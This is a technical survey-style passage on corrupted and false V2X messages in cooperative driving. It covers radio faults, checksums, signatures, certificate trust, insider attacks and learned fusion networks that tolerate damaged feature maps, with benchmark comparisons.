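# Corrupted and false messages in cooperative driving: channel faults, injected messages and the defences tested against them

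## What vehicles send each other and how it can go wrong

Vehicle-to-everything (V2X) communication is radio communication between a vehicle and other vehicles, roadside equipment or networks. It gives a vehicle information that its own sensors cannot supply, such as the location of a hazard hidden behind a truck or around a bend. Many V2X applications only warn the driver, but automated vehicles can act on the information directly. In research systems, a neural network uses data from several vehicles at once to detect objects or to choose the steering and braking itself. Cooperative perception means detecting objects by combining a vehicle's own sensor data with data received from others.

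Each vehicle then depends on data it did not collect. That data can be corrupted in transmission, arrive late, never arrive, or be false when sent. As a result, the receiving vehicle, which many papers call the ego vehicle, may brake unnecessarily or hit an obstacle.

Most V2X messages are broadcasts that any receiver in range can use. They travel over either dedicated short-range communication (DSRC), a relative of Wi-Fi, or cellular V2X (C-V2X), which grew out of mobile phone standards. *Survey on Misbehavior Detection in Cooperative Intelligent Transportation Systems* (van der Heijden, Dietzel and colleagues, 2016) gives a typical range of 100 to 500 metres for DSRC, depending heavily on nearby buildings.

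### The standard messages

SAE International's *J2735* (2024) defines the V2X messages used in North America, and the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) defines those used in Europe.

| Message | Content |
|---|---|
| Basic Safety Message (BSM, North America) or Cooperative Awareness Message (CAM, Europe) | The sender's own position, speed, heading and size, sent periodically |
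| Collective Perception Message (CPM) | A list of objects that the sender's sensors have detected |
| Decentralized Environmental Notification Message (DENM) | A warning of a hazard or event, such as emergency braking or a traffic jam |
| Signal Phase and Timing (SPaT) | The current state of a traffic light and the timing of its changes |
| MAP | The layout of an intersection and the signal that governs each lane |

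A BSM or CAM describes only its sender, while a CPM describes third parties, including pedestrians, animals and cars that have no radio. Under ETSI's *Collective Perception Service* (2023), each object entry should contain at least a detection time and a position, and the sender can add details of its sensors and of the stretches of road they cover. The coverage details let a receiver tell an empty road from an unobserved one.

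### One message from sensor to brakes

Suppose a delivery truck waits at a junction. Its lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances, detects a cyclist hidden from an approaching car. The truck broadcasts the detection in a collective perception message (CPM), and the car has to decide whether to brake.

The truck's software first collects the detection, the time and an estimate of the truck's own position. A defective sensor can produce a false reading, and a satellite-positioning error can shift every object in the message by the same amount. An attacker with physical access can inject false readings into the truck's internal data network, and someone outside the truck can disturb a camera with a laser pointer. In any of these cases, the truck can send a false message even if the rest of its equipment works correctly.

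Next, the software encodes the message by selecting the objects worth including and packing them into the standard format. A bug can attach the wrong timestamp or omit the cyclist, and an attacker who controls the software can write anything into the message. In *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions*, Gaber, Wahid and colleagues (2026) insert their simulated attacks on status messages before encoding, so that the falsified messages go through the same radio and decoding steps as genuine ones.

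The truck then signs the message, which lets receivers verify that an authorised sender produced it and that nobody has altered it since. The signing hardware cannot check the content against the road, so it will also sign a message that reports a cyclist who does not exist.

Distance, buildings and interference weaken the radio signal, and some bits arrive flipped. The fraction of flipped bits is the bit error rate. A checksum, a few extra bits computed from the packet, lets the receiver detect this damage and discard the packet. Discarded packets count as packet loss, as do packets that never arrive. Heavy traffic on the channel causes delays and further losses. An attacker can also jam the channel with noise or retransmit old messages they have recorded.

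Software in the car unpacks the message and passes it to a driving application or to a local dynamic map, a database that can hold both the car's own sensor data and received objects. ETSI makes checking the content's validity optional at this stage. The car then combines its own data with the received data, a step called fusion. It converts the cyclist's position into its own coordinates and looks for a match among its own detections. If either vehicle has misjudged its own position, or if their clocks disagree, the car places the cyclist in the wrong spot even though the message arrived intact.

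By the time a car chooses a manoeuvre, the delays in sending and processing messages have added up. Hu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving*, count encoding, transmission, queueing, fusion, planning, control computation and actuator response against a single time budget. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car travels about seven metres during a half-second delay.

Vehicle engineers already had names for many of these faults. AUTOSAR, an industry partnership that standardises vehicle software, defines several in its *RS E2E* specification, among them repetition, loss, delay and insertion of information. The companion specification, *PRS E2EProtocol*, also covers incorrect sequence, corruption, and asymmetric information sent from one sender to several receivers. These terms describe faults in delivery, so they don't cover a false reading that is delivered perfectly,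 such as the false cyclist. The two problems therefore need separate terms. Corruption is an unintended change to data between the sender's computation and the receiver's use of it, and a false message is one whose content does not match the world, whether through malice or malfunction.

### What a learned system does with the data

Vehicles can share data at three stages of processing, and the choice determines what a fault looks like when it reaches the neural network.

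In early fusion, vehicles send raw sensor data. The receiving vehicle moves all the lidar points into one coordinate system and runs a single neural network on the combined point cloud. Hu and colleagues say this method provides the most information, especially about small, distant or half-hidden objects, but also puts the most load on the radio link. Small errors in position or timing make the same car appear twice in the combined cloud.

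Intermediate fusion splits the neural network between vehicles. Each sender runs the first layers and transmits the resulting feature map, a grid of numbers usually laid out as a view from above. The receiving vehicle aligns the incoming grids with its own and merges them, often with an attention mechanism, which learns how much weight to give each sender at each location. The remaining layers turn the merged grid into detected objects. Most current research uses intermediate fusion because it needs less bandwidth than sending raw sensor data and keeps more detail than sending an object list.

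With late fusion, each vehicle detects objects itself and sends a box for each one, with its position, size, speed and class. The receiver matches boxes that seem to refer to the same object and combines them, for example by averaging. Messages are small and losing one does limited harm, but combining boxes cannot recover an object that every sender's detector missed.

A CPM is suited to late fusion. None of the standard messages in the table above carries a feature map, so the approach that researchers favour needs a different format. Feature maps are also harder to check. A simple rule can reject a report of a car 40 metres long, but no such rule works on a single number in a feature map, because that number has no physical meaning on its own.

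### COOPERNAUT, a driver fed by other vehicles

An end-to-end driver goes beyond detection, using one network to turn sensor data into vehicle controls. Cui, Qiu and colleagues (2022) built *COOPERNAUT*, an early end-to-end driver that takes in data from neighbouring vehicles.

Each neighbouring vehicle averages 65,536 lidar points down to 2,048, and an encoder network reduces these to 128 keypoints. Each keypoint has a position and 128 learned numbers that summarise its surroundings. The receiving vehicle accepts messages from at most three neighbours, chosen at random, and converts the keypoints to its own coordinates. Where several keypoints fall into the same small cube of space, it keeps the largest value of each learned number. Another network layer merges the result with the vehicle's own data, and a final stage outputs throttle, brake and steering.

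The team trained this policy (the learned rule that turns inputs into actions) to imitate an expert program that had the lidar data of all neighbours and the true positions and speeds of other traffic. The network first learned from recordings of the expert's drives. Later the network drove part of the time while the expert supplied the correct action for each situation it got into, so it also learned to recover from its own errors.

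The team built three test scenarios in CARLA, an open driving simulator: overtaking a truck using the oncoming lane, turning left across traffic hidden by a truck, and crossing an intersection while another car runs a red light. Each model drove 27 accident-prone configurations of each scenario in three repeated runs. A model succeeded if it reached the target in time without a collision.

| Scenario | Success, no sharing | Success, raw data shared | Success, COOPERNAUT | Collisions, no sharing | Collisions, raw data shared | Collisions, COOPERNAUT |
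|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | 45.3% | 81.9% | 90.5% | 35.8% | 11.9% | 4.5% |
| Left turn | 40.3% | 72.8% | 80.7% | 55.6% | 26.3% | 18.1% |
| Red-light violation | 47.3% | 78.6% | 80.7% | 51.4% | 17.7% | 17.7% |

Sharing raises the success rate by about 40 percentage points on average. The lead over the raw-data version is weaker evidence, because the team had to cut that version to 4,096 points in total to stay within memory limits.

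Cui and colleagues report that their messages need 5.1 megabits per second of bandwidth, compared with 60 for raw data. Using real radios on moving vehicles, they measured a capacity of 2.0 megabits per second for DSRC and 7.2 for C-V2X, so only C-V2X could carry the messages. Even that looks optimistic, because the design calls for three senders and one alone already needs roughly 5.1 megabits per second, given ten messages per second, 128 keypoints per message, 131 numbers per keypoint and 32 bits per number.

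The study provides little evidence about faults. The policy tolerated a simulated loss of 5 per cent of packets, but the team did not model transmission delay or network protocols and assumed accurate positioning. No test included a false message. Later systems have extended the driving models considerably. *V2X-WAM* (2026), which presents its own cooperative driving model, traces this development from COOPERNAUT through UniV2X (2025), which also builds maps and predicts occupied space, to AURORA (2026), which adds vision-language reasoning and roadside views.

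### Accidents, outsiders and insiders

Van der Heijden and colleagues distinguish faulty senders, which produce wrong data unintentionally, from malicious ones. Their example of a faulty sender is a thermometer that reports minus 50 degrees. The receiving vehicle may be unable to tell the two apart, and the difference hardly matters for its immediate decision, because reporting a cyclist five metres out of place is equally dangerous either way. They therefore use the term misbehaviour detection to cover both cases, meaning judging from a message's content and context whether its sender is faulty or lying. Intent does matter when choosing a defence, because an attacker, unlike a broken sensor, can try to make false data look plausible and adapt to the checks it expects.

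The important distinction among attackers is between outsiders, who have no valid credentials, and insiders, who do. Outsiders can jam the channel and replay recorded messages, although timestamps limit how useful replays are. Only insiders can produce new messages that pass the signature check. An attacker can become an insider without breaking any cryptography, by owning an equipped car, extracting the keys from an old radio unit, or feeding false sensor readings to the software that uses the keys. Roadside units are also open to tampering because they stand unattended.

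In a typical insider attack, the attacker injects a false message, such as a report of a vehicle that does not exist. Van der Heijden and colleagues describe an attacker who invents a traffic jam to clear the road ahead, and a more dangerous case in which a false braking message reaches a platoon of cars driving close together. A Sybil attack multiplies the effect by making one attacker look like many vehicles. It exploits the short-lived pseudonyms that vehicles sign with, instead of a permanent identity, to protect privacy. An attacker who uses several pseudonyms at once can pose as several vehicles. Gaber and colleagues implemented 76 attack profiles in nine groups, ranging from false speeds and headings to message flooding and ghost vehicles. All of these attacks are physically limited, because the attacker has to be within radio range and cannot freely decide which messages each nearby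 car receives.

### Out of date, wrong or absent

The receiving vehicle usually cannot observe the cause of a fault and can only work with the information it has. *LAST-V2X* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a simulation study of message faults, distinguishes three conditions for this information.

A receiver can detect out-of-date information by computing its age, which is the current time minus the timestamp of the newest message it has accepted. Loss and delay both increase this age, and once it passes a limit the vehicle can switch to relying on its own sensors. Wu and colleagues use limits of 0.3 to 0.5 seconds for status messages and one second for traffic-light timing. If a neighbour broadcasts ten times per second, losing about five messages in a row exceeds the half-second limit.

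The second condition is information that is current but wrong. Messages keep arriving with fresh timestamps, but the SPaT data shows green after the light has turned red, or the MAP data assigns the car to the wrong lane's signal. An age limit can't catch these errors. It also relies on the timestamp inside the message, so a faulty clock or a forged time can make old data look new, and the limit then misses that too.

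Information is absent when nobody generated it, as when a crossing car has no V2X radio. The receiver has no earlier message whose age it could track, so it has no sign that anything is missing. Wu and colleagues apply the term only to data that never existed, but the receiver can't distinguish this case from one in which all of a vehicle's messages have been lost since it came into range.

Attackers can cause any of these three conditions. Jamming makes data about known vehicles go stale and hides new ones, while injection produces data that is recent but wrong. Researchers disagree about which condition deserves the most effort and where in the vehicle the defence belongs, and their work reflects roughly five views.

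- Checksums and signatures turn damage into loss, so a learned model has to cope with missing data and should hardly ever meet corrupted data.
- Damaged data is still worth using, because a suitably trained network can extract information from a feature map that a strict receiver would have thrown away.
- Receivers must check signed messages for truth, since an insider's false message passes every cryptographic test.
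- Receivers must compare senders with one another, because independent observers of the same road can expose one whose data does not fit.
- The driving policy itself must withstand false messages, given that some will get through whatever stands in front of it.

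## The view that checksums and signatures turn damage into loss

Radio links flip bits constantly, but almost none of those flipped bits reach an application. The receiver repairs what it can and discards the rest, so a neural network that uses the messages gets either exactly what the sender transmitted or nothing. If that is right, training the network on randomly flipped bits prepares it for something that almost never happens, and engineers would do better to prepare it for missing messages.

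### From flipped bits to discarded packets

Error-correcting codes repair damaged bits. The sender's radio computes redundant bits from the data and transmits them along with it. A crude code would send every bit three times and let the receiver take the majority. Practical codes need less repetition, because each transmitted bit depends on several data bits and the receiver looks for the data that best explains everything it received. If noise causes more errors than the code can correct, some wrong bits remain. *Large Data Transfer Optimization for Improved Robustness in Real-Time V2X-Communication* (Bendrick, Sperling and Ernst, 2024) counts only these remaining errors in its bit error rate.

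A cyclic redundancy check (CRC), the usual kind of checksum, then looks for the remaining errors. The sender treats the packet as one long binary number, divides it by a fixed 33-bit number using arithmetic without carrying, and appends the 32-bit remainder. The receiver repeats the division and discards the packet if the remainders differ. The check misses an error only if the pattern of flipped bits is a multiple of the divisor. It therefore catches any error that spans 32 bits or fewer, including a single flipped bit, and misses about one in 2³² (4.3 billion) longer random patterns.

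If one bit in 100,000 is still wrong after error correction, and errors are independent, the probability that a 2,400-bit status message arrives intact is (1 − 0.00001)^2400, or 97.6 per cent. All but about one in 4 billion of the other 2.4 per cent fail the CRC checksum, so a damaged message gets through about once in 180 billion messages. A car that hears 100 neighbours ten times a second would have to drive non-stop for nearly six years to receive one. The true rate is even lower, because most damaged messages at this error rate contain a single flipped bit, which the CRC always catches.

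The first cellular V2X standard, which builds on the LTE phone network, has a shorter, 24-bit CRC, which misses about one random error pattern in 17 million. On the same assumptions, the car would receive a damaged message that the CRC missed roughly every eight days, so the argument depends more on the signature for these radios.

Losing 2.4 per cent of status messages does little harm, because the previous message is only a tenth of a second older and the car can extrapolate from it. About five losses in a row would exceed the half-second age limit that Wu and colleagues use. If losses were independent, the chance of losing five given messages would be about one in 130 million. But real losses cluster, because a truck that blocks one message usually blocks the next, so the average loss rate is a poor guide to how often a car loses track of a neighbour. Bendrick and colleagues represent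 this clustering with a channel that switches between a good and a bad state with fixed probabilities. If the average loss stays at 2.4 per cent but another loss follows each one half the time, the chance of losing five messages in a row rises to about one in 675.

### What a signature adds

A CRC involves no secret, so an attacker who changes a message can compute a new checksum to match. A CRC can also miss accidental damage. When a roadside unit forwards a message, it computes a new CRC, which will match even if the unit's faulty memory has already flipped a bit in the message. A digital signature detects both kinds of change, because only the original sender can produce it.

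In North America, IEEE 1609.2, a standard of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, defines the format for signed messages. Its 2022 revision uses the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm, and a new draft is nearly complete, according to the Rochester Institute of Technology (RIT, 2026). Europe uses a closely related format, which ETSI (2017) defined as a profile of the IEEE standard, meaning a selection from its options. The current version is ETSI's *Security header and certificate formats* (2026).

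Each sender has a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key. To sign a message, the sender computes a hash, a fingerprint of typically 256 bits that changes completely if a single input bit changes. According to ETSI, the inputs are the encoded message and the sender's certificate. The sender then combines the hash with its private key to produce the signature. The receiver recomputes the hash from what arrived and uses the public key to check whether the signature fits. Nobody without the private key can produce a fitting signature in any realistic amount of time, and random damage is no more likely to leave a message with a signature that fits.

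The receiver also needs a reason to trust the public key, so it relies on a certificate, a short document in which an authority vouches for the key with its own signature. *ITS cybersecurity controls*, from ISO/TC 204, the international standards committee for transport systems, describes a chain of such certificates. A root authority is at the top, and every device already holds its certificate. The root certifies intermediate authorities, one of which gives the vehicle a long-term enrolment credential that proves its identity. The vehicle uses that credential to request the short-lived certificates it signs messages with, which are called authorisation tickets in Europe and pseudonym certificates in North America. The receiver follows the signatures up the chain until it reaches a root it trusts.

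The rare damaged message that passes the CRC will fail the signature check. The argument is hard to fault for the standard messages, provided the receiver verifies the signature before using the content.

### Why a feature map hardly ever arrives complete

The same defences cause much greater losses when the data is large. In *V2X-DSC*, a proposal for compressing feature maps, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a typical map as a grid of 256 by 256 cells with 64 values in each. At 32 bits per value, the map takes up 134 million bits, or about 16 megabytes, and sending it ten times a second would require more than a gigabit per second. They give the capacity of DSRC as about 10 megabits per second and that of C-V2X as 50 to 100, shared among all neighbours. They conclude that feature maps often need to shrink by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

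After 100-fold compression, the map fills 112 packets of 12,000 bits each, about the largest size that ordinary networks carry. At a bit error rate of 1 in 100,000, each packet has an 11.3 per cent chance of being damaged.

| | Status message | Feature map, compressed 1,000-fold | Feature map, compressed 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size in bits | 2,400 | 134,000 | 1,342,000 |
| Packets | 1 | 12 | 112 |
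| Packets discarded, on average | 0.02 | 1.3 | 13 |
| Chance of complete arrival | 97.6% | 26% | 1.5 in a million |

At ten maps a second, each compressed 100-fold, the receiver would get one complete map every 19 hours. If it accepted only complete maps, it would gain almost nothing from cooperation, even though 99.999 per cent of the bits arrived correctly.

Resending lost packets would fix much of this. If the sender repeats missing packets up to three times, with the same 11.3 per cent risk of loss each time, the complete map arrives 98 per cent of the time. Bendrick and colleagues work on a protocol of this kind, and count a transfer as reliable only if every fragment arrives before a deadline, typically 100 milliseconds. But they assume a newer, faster Wi-Fi standard, because the radios designed for V2X are too slow for large sensor data. Even without resending, the map compressed 100-fold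 needs 13.4 megabits per second, which is more than DSRC offers. In a broadcast, each receiver also misses different packets, so the sender has to repeat more of them.

Another remedy is to send less data. Bendrick and colleagues cite a simulation in which sending only the relevant parts of a camera image reduced the data from 2.76 megabytes to at most 36.3 kilobytes.

Any data still missing at the deadline leaves a hole in the map. *Temporal Residual Bottleneck for Robust Asynchronous Collaborative Perception* (2026) adds that delays can also leave outdated values there. On this view, the learned model's real task is to work with a map that has holes and outdated values.

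### Rebuilding the map from what arrives

One early approach was to predict the missing data from earlier data. Ren, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Interruption-Aware Cooperative Perception for V2X Communication-Aided Autonomous Driving*, assumed that the receiver loses a sender's entire message when an interruption occurs. Their system, V2X-INCOP, stores the merged feature maps from the last three time steps and uses a network to predict the current map from them. The vehicle then merges this prediction with the other data as if it came from another sender. During training, a second network that received uninterrupted data supplied the target for the prediction. The team started with low loss rates and widened the range by 20 percentage points every five passes through the training data.

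Averaged over loss rates from 0 to 90 per cent, V2X-INCOP outperformed a vehicle working alone by up to 14.06 per cent on the simulated OPV2V dataset and 12.07 per cent on DAIR-V2X, which comes from real roads. The method depends on someone having reported an object before the interruption, so it cannot recover a cyclist who first appears while the link is down.

*LR-V2X* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds the map from the part of the current message that arrived, without using earlier messages. The sender's encoder shrinks a grid of 128 by 256 cells to 16 by 32 and keeps 64 values per cell, which reduces the message from 8 megabytes to 128 kilobytes. Lost packets leave zeros in the smaller grid.

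The receiver rebuilds the full grid in two stages. A four-layer decoder first enlarges the small grid to its original size. Each surviving cell influences an area that overlaps its neighbours' areas, so the values spread into the holes and produce a rough guess. The receiver then adds random noise to this guess, and a diffusion transformer, a network that learns to remove noise, turns it into the final map. The transformer also takes in the incomplete small grid, the receiving vehicle's own feature map and the relative position of the two vehicles. LR-V2X needs only one denoising step because it starts from a usable guess, whereas image generators of the same family start from pure noise and remove it over many steps.

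The team trained the system on complete messages, with no packet loss, but added varying amounts of noise to the rough guess. The network therefore learned to work from guesses of very different quality.

For the test, Yang and colleagues dropped each cell of the transmitted grid with a probability of 90 per cent. They compared seven other methods. AttnFuse, F-Cooper, CoBEVT, V2X-ViT and HEAL send the full 8-megabyte map and differ mainly in how they merge it. CodeFilling sends references to a shared codebook of feature patterns, and GenComm, which the team reimplemented, also generates features with a diffusion model. The measure is mean average precision (mAP), which rewards finding real objects and penalises false detections. A detection counts as correct if the predicted box overlaps the true one by at least a set fraction of their combined area, here 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. These are the results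 on DAIR-V2X:

| Method | Message size | mAP at 0.3 | mAP at 0.5 | mAP at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle on its own | none | 62.51 | 59.33 | 49.67 |
| GenComm, 90% loss | 128 KB | 48.03 | 43.16 | 23.27 |
| CodeFilling, 90% loss | 128 KB | 63.38 | 60.93 | 50.62 |
| HEAL, 90% loss | 8 MB | 64.43 | 61.68 | 50.50 |
| CoBEVT, 90% loss | 8 MB | 68.83 | 63.55 | 44.47 |
| V2X-ViT, 90% loss | 8 MB | 68.78 | 64.33 | 50.97 |
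| F-Cooper, 90% loss | 8 MB | 67.89 | 65.90 | 52.87 |
| AttnFuse, 90% loss | 8 MB | 66.87 | 66.20 | 52.56 |
| LR-V2X, 90% loss | 128 KB | 69.35 | 66.90 | 53.37 |
| LR-V2X, no loss | 128 KB | 81.03 | 76.16 | 57.74 |

At the 0.5 threshold, LR-V2X keeps a little under half of the gain that cooperation provides when nothing is lost. It leads the best 8-megabyte methods by less than a point, but they have a large advantage in this test because a tenth of 8 megabytes is still 819 kilobytes, more than six times the entire LR-V2X message. When the team limited those methods to 128 kilobytes as well, the best of them, CoBEVT, scored 62.85, compared with 66.90 for LR-V2X.

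The noise is essential. A version without it scored 59.68 at 90 per cent loss, almost the same as a vehicle on its own. The receiving vehicle's own map is just as important. In a test without packet loss, adding it to a version that had only the rough guess raised mAP at the 0.3 threshold by 11.62 points. Yang and colleagues attribute this gain to the overlap between what the two vehicles see. The rebuilt map is therefore probably weakest where only the sender has a view, and covering those places is the main reason to cooperate.

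Several results count against relying on LR-V2X as it stands. When losses came in contiguous blocks, F-Cooper, which sends 8-megabyte messages, overtook it, scoring 65.08 against 64.21. Block losses may be more realistic, since one packet of 12,000 bits would carry about six neighbouring cells unless the sender deliberately scattered them. The comparison also left out V2X-INCOP, and none of the seven competing methods it did include had been trained for packet loss.

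On V2XREAL, a second real-world dataset, merging a badly incomplete map gave worse results for pedestrians than ignoring it. LR-V2X again had the best average at 90 per cent loss, but it scored only 28.55 for pedestrians at the 0.3 threshold, against 36.39 for a vehicle on its own. The paper may have mixed up the classes in its single-vehicle results, where cars score implausibly low, but the finding would still hold because every class there scores above 28.55.

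Speed and bandwidth are also practical obstacles. LR-V2X processed about six frames per second on DAIR-V2X, and sending ten of its messages per second would need 10.5 megabits per second, more than the 7.2 that Cui and colleagues measured for C-V2X. The test also leaves out a problem with signatures. If one signature covers the whole map, the receiver can't verify the signature when a single packet is missing, because it can no longer compute the hash. The sender would have to sign every packet separately, or sign a list of packet hashes and make sure that the list arrives.

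Late fusion avoids most of these problems, since its object lists take at most 5.4 kilobytes and fit into four packets. Without loss, it scored 66.33 on DAIR-V2X at the 0.5 threshold, about the same as LR-V2X with 90 per cent loss. The late fusion score is doubtful, because the accompanying scores for short, middle and long range are identical to those of the single vehicle. On V2XREAL, late fusion without loss scored 35.10, against 38.60 for LR-V2X with 90 per cent loss. Ren and colleagues also found that small positioning errors made late fusion perform worse than a vehicle on its own.

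### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature protects data only after it is signed. Data that was already wrong, because of a positioning error, a memory fault or an insider's lie, still arrives with a valid signature. For this reason, others argue that receivers should also check whether signed messages are true.

The scheme also depends on who may issue certificates. Europe allows several root authorities. The European Commission Joint Research Centre's *C-ITS Point of Contact (CPOC) Protocol* (2019) describes how a central contact point collects their certificates for the European Certificate Trust List, which goes to vehicles and roadside units. A receiver that relies on the list accepts vehicles certified under any root on it, so one careless authority can undermine the security the others provide.

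In *All Cars Are Broadcasting*, a talk that the German hacker association Chaos Computer Club released in November, Misell (2026) promised to show listeners how to get their own root authority onto the EU list. Misell points out that anyone with an ESP32, a cheap microcontroller, can already send and receive these messages, because they are simple Wi-Fi packets. Such a person lacks only the certificates of a trusted sender. With a root on the list, an outsider could certify any number of invented vehicles, and neither the CRC nor the signature check would stop their messages.

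How serious this would be depends on the level of the list affected. Microsec's *Understanding ECTL levels* (2024), from a company that sells certificate services, describes a level L0 for tests and pilots, an intermediate L1, and an L2 for regular operation. A stranger's root at L0 would be embarrassing, while one at L2 could cause any production car that relies on the list to accept false messages. Misell's announcement does not state the level. The European Commission, which publishes the list, describes the website as a pilot and does not guarantee that its data are accurate.

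People who can run these authorities well are hard to find. In *Operation of Public Key Infrastructures*, Wille, Skytterholm and Meland (2025) interviewed 12 specialists, mainly from European road authorities, and found few systems in regular operation and a shortage of experts. Their German interviewee thought the strict procedures were hard to follow consistently over time.

Cars can also ignore genuine messages because they don't trust the certificates used to sign them. Austria's motorway operator, ASFiNAG, signs its roadside messages through Volkswagen's certificate system. When ASFiNAG chose it in 2019, Volkswagen was the only manufacturer with the technology in cars on the road, and those cars trusted Volkswagen's certificates. The Austrian interviewee told Wille and colleagues that if Austria moved to the EU root alone, its messages would be completely secure but the cars would not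 display them.

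## The view that damaged data is still worth using

Discarding damaged packets does little harm to status messages, but a large feature map then seldom arrives complete, even though many of its numbers are redundant. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AFFormer* that there is rarely time to resend lost data, that discarding it deprives the car of useful context, and that even a corrupted map may hold clues to what the sender detected. In their view, the receiver should keep the damaged map, and the fusion network should learn how much to rely on each part.

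### What one flipped bit does

The harm depends on which bit flips. The standard status messages give latitude as a whole number of ten-millionths of a degree, and each unit is about 1.1 centimetres. Counting from zero at the least significant bit, bit 7 represents 128 units, so flipping it shifts the vehicle's reported position about 1.4 metres north or south. Flipping bit 10 shifts it about 11 metres, and flipping bit 20 about 12 kilometres. A receiver can reject a position 12 kilometres away because it is beyond radio range, but the middle bits are dangerous because errors of 1.4 or 11 metres look plausible.

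Neural networks often store features as 32-bit floating-point numbers. One bit holds the sign, eight hold an exponent (a power of two), and 23 hold the fraction. A feature of 0.5 changes as follows:

| Bit flipped | 0.5 becomes |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.50000006 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Highest exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

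The last of these would dominate any sum or average that included it, and each further network layer would spread it to neighbouring cells. The uncompressed map that Zeng and colleagues describe has 134 million bits. At a bit error rate of 1 in 100,000, about 1,340 of them would flip, and about 42 of those would be highest exponent bits. Not all of those 42 flips would do great harm, because a feature of exactly zero would only change to 2.

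Two simple precautions remove the extreme cases. The receiver can clip every value to the range that genuine features occupy, or the sender can round features to 8-bit whole numbers, so that a flipped bit shifts a value by at most about half its range. *Semantic Communication for Cooperative Perception using HARQ* (2024) reports that rounding did not affect detection accuracy when the step size was well chosen.

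### From random noise to a model of the radio channel

In *Learning for Vehicle-to-Vehicle Cooperative Perception under Lossy Communication*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2022) made an early attempt to train a network on damaged maps. They drew a probability between 0 and 1 and, with that probability, replaced each value in the received maps with a random number between 0 and 29.5, the range of the genuine features. On average, this replaced half the values in a map.

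Their repair network, LCRN, takes the damaged map and computes 25 weights for each cell. It then replaces the cell with the weighted sum of the 5-by-5 block around it, and training penalises any difference from the undamaged original. A second module, V2VAM, merges the repaired maps, using the receiving vehicle's own intact map to weight each received feature.

The table gives average precision in per cent on simulated towns from the OPV2V dataset, at an overlap threshold of 0.5.

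| Method | Trained clean, tested clean | Trained clean, tested damaged | Trained damaged, tested clean | Trained damaged, tested damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle on its own | 67.9 | 67.9 | 67.9 | 67.9 |
| F-Cooper | 84.4 | 3.6 | 67.7 | 67.7 |
| CoBEVT | 91.4 | 8.9 | 87.1 | 76.8 |
| V2X-ViT | 84.0 | 8.3 | 79.3 | 77.0 |
| V2VAM (with LCRN in the last two columns) | 92.6 | 8.5 | 88.7 | 84.1 |

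Networks trained only on clean data detected almost nothing when the data they received was damaged, although each still had an undamaged map from its own vehicle. Training on damaged data restored most of the accuracy but lowered V2VAM's accuracy on clean data by about four points. Even with this training, F-Cooper, CoBEVT and V2X-ViT did worse on damaged data than a vehicle on its own at the stricter threshold of 0.7.

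The noise is hard to justify. Li and colleagues name packet loss as a cause of the damage, but a lost packet leaves a gap in the data rather than a random number.

*Self-supervised Adaptive Weighting for Cooperative Perception in V2V Communications* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) replaced the arbitrary noise with a model of the radio channel. In the model, the signal weakens with distance and undergoes Rician fading, the fluctuation that occurs when reflections add to or cancel a direct signal. The receiver then adds noise. The signal-to-noise ratio compares the strength of signal and noise in decibels. At 0 dB they are equally strong, and each further 10 dB makes the signal ten times stronger relative to the noise.

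Their remedy is to multiply each sender's whole map by a single weight between 0 and 1. A small network computes the weight by comparing the received map with the car's own. It trains without labelled objects, on lightly damaged (30 dB) and heavily damaged (−10 dB) copies of each map, and learns to make the weighted copy resemble the original as closely as possible. A very noisy copy at full strength resembles the original least, so the network learns to give such copies a low weight.

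They tested the detectors on WINNER II, a multipath channel model not used in training. At 10 dB and a threshold of 0.7, a detector trained on clean data scored 5.4 per cent, one trained with simulated fading scored 48.7, and one with the added weights scored 77.2. A vehicle using only its own data scored about 60, so the damaged data was worth using at this noise level. At −10 dB the weighted version scored 57.6, so it had gained nothing from the other vehicles' data and had only learned to ignore it.

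### How AFFormer works

AFFormer also simulates the radio channel, but it weighs the received data cell by cell. If a sender transmits the feature map f, the receiving vehicle gets

f̂ = G · |h| · f + n

G is the loss of strength with distance, |h| is a random fading factor, and n is random noise, drawn separately for every value in the map. G equals 10^(−(PL(d) − PL(d₀))/20), where PL is the path loss in decibels, d the distance and d₀ a reference distance. In free space G is d₀/d, so doubling the distance halves every feature. Zhou and colleagues use free-space loss for roadside units and the WINNER II model between vehicles. Fading is Rician for roadside and motorway links. Between vehicles in cities it is Rayleigh, which assumes no direct signal path.

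A link budget determines the strength of the noise. The received power is the transmit power plus antenna gains minus path loss, and the signal-to-noise ratio is the received power minus the receiver's noise power, all in decibels. The variance of the noise n is the average power of the faded map divided by 10^(ratio/10).

The network first applies attention across vehicles. For each cell, it compares the car's own feature with the features that all vehicles report for the same place, and gives more weight to those that match better. It then does the same across time, comparing the current result with earlier frames. Real objects persist from one frame to the next while the noise changes, which helps the network tell them apart.

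AFFormer next applies attention across space, so that a damaged cell can use information from around it. On a grid of 48 by 176 cells, comparing every cell with every other would take 71 million comparisons. AFFormer compares cells only within the same row or column, which takes about 1.9 million. This cut the time for the step from 32.6 to 3.5 milliseconds.

AFFormer then merges the row and column results into one map, weighting them by uncertainty. At each cell, it converts each result's feature values into probabilities p that add up to one and computes their entropy, −Σ p log p. Entropy is low when a few values dominate, which the method treats as a sign of confidence. The lower-entropy result gets more weight, but the formula limits its share to about 65 per cent. The step can therefore favour the clearer result but cannot suppress a cell that is damaged in both. Removing the step lowered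 the score by less than half a point on either dataset at the 0.5 threshold.

During training, AFFormer learns from a teacher network that receives the raw lidar points of all vehicles over a perfect channel. AFFormer itself receives damaged feature maps and learns to match the teacher's merged map, the teacher's detections and the true objects. Cars would run only AFFormer. Training without the teacher lowered accuracy on DAIR-V2X at the 0.7 threshold from 62.54 to 55.65.

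### What the accuracy figures support

Zhou and colleagues trained and tested all methods with the same simulated damage. V2XSet is a simulated dataset, and each scene in these tests has up to five cooperating vehicles and roadside units. DAIR-V2X pairs one real car with one roadside unit. The scores are average precision at the 0.5 threshold. DSRC in this table is a fusion method unrelated to the radio standard.

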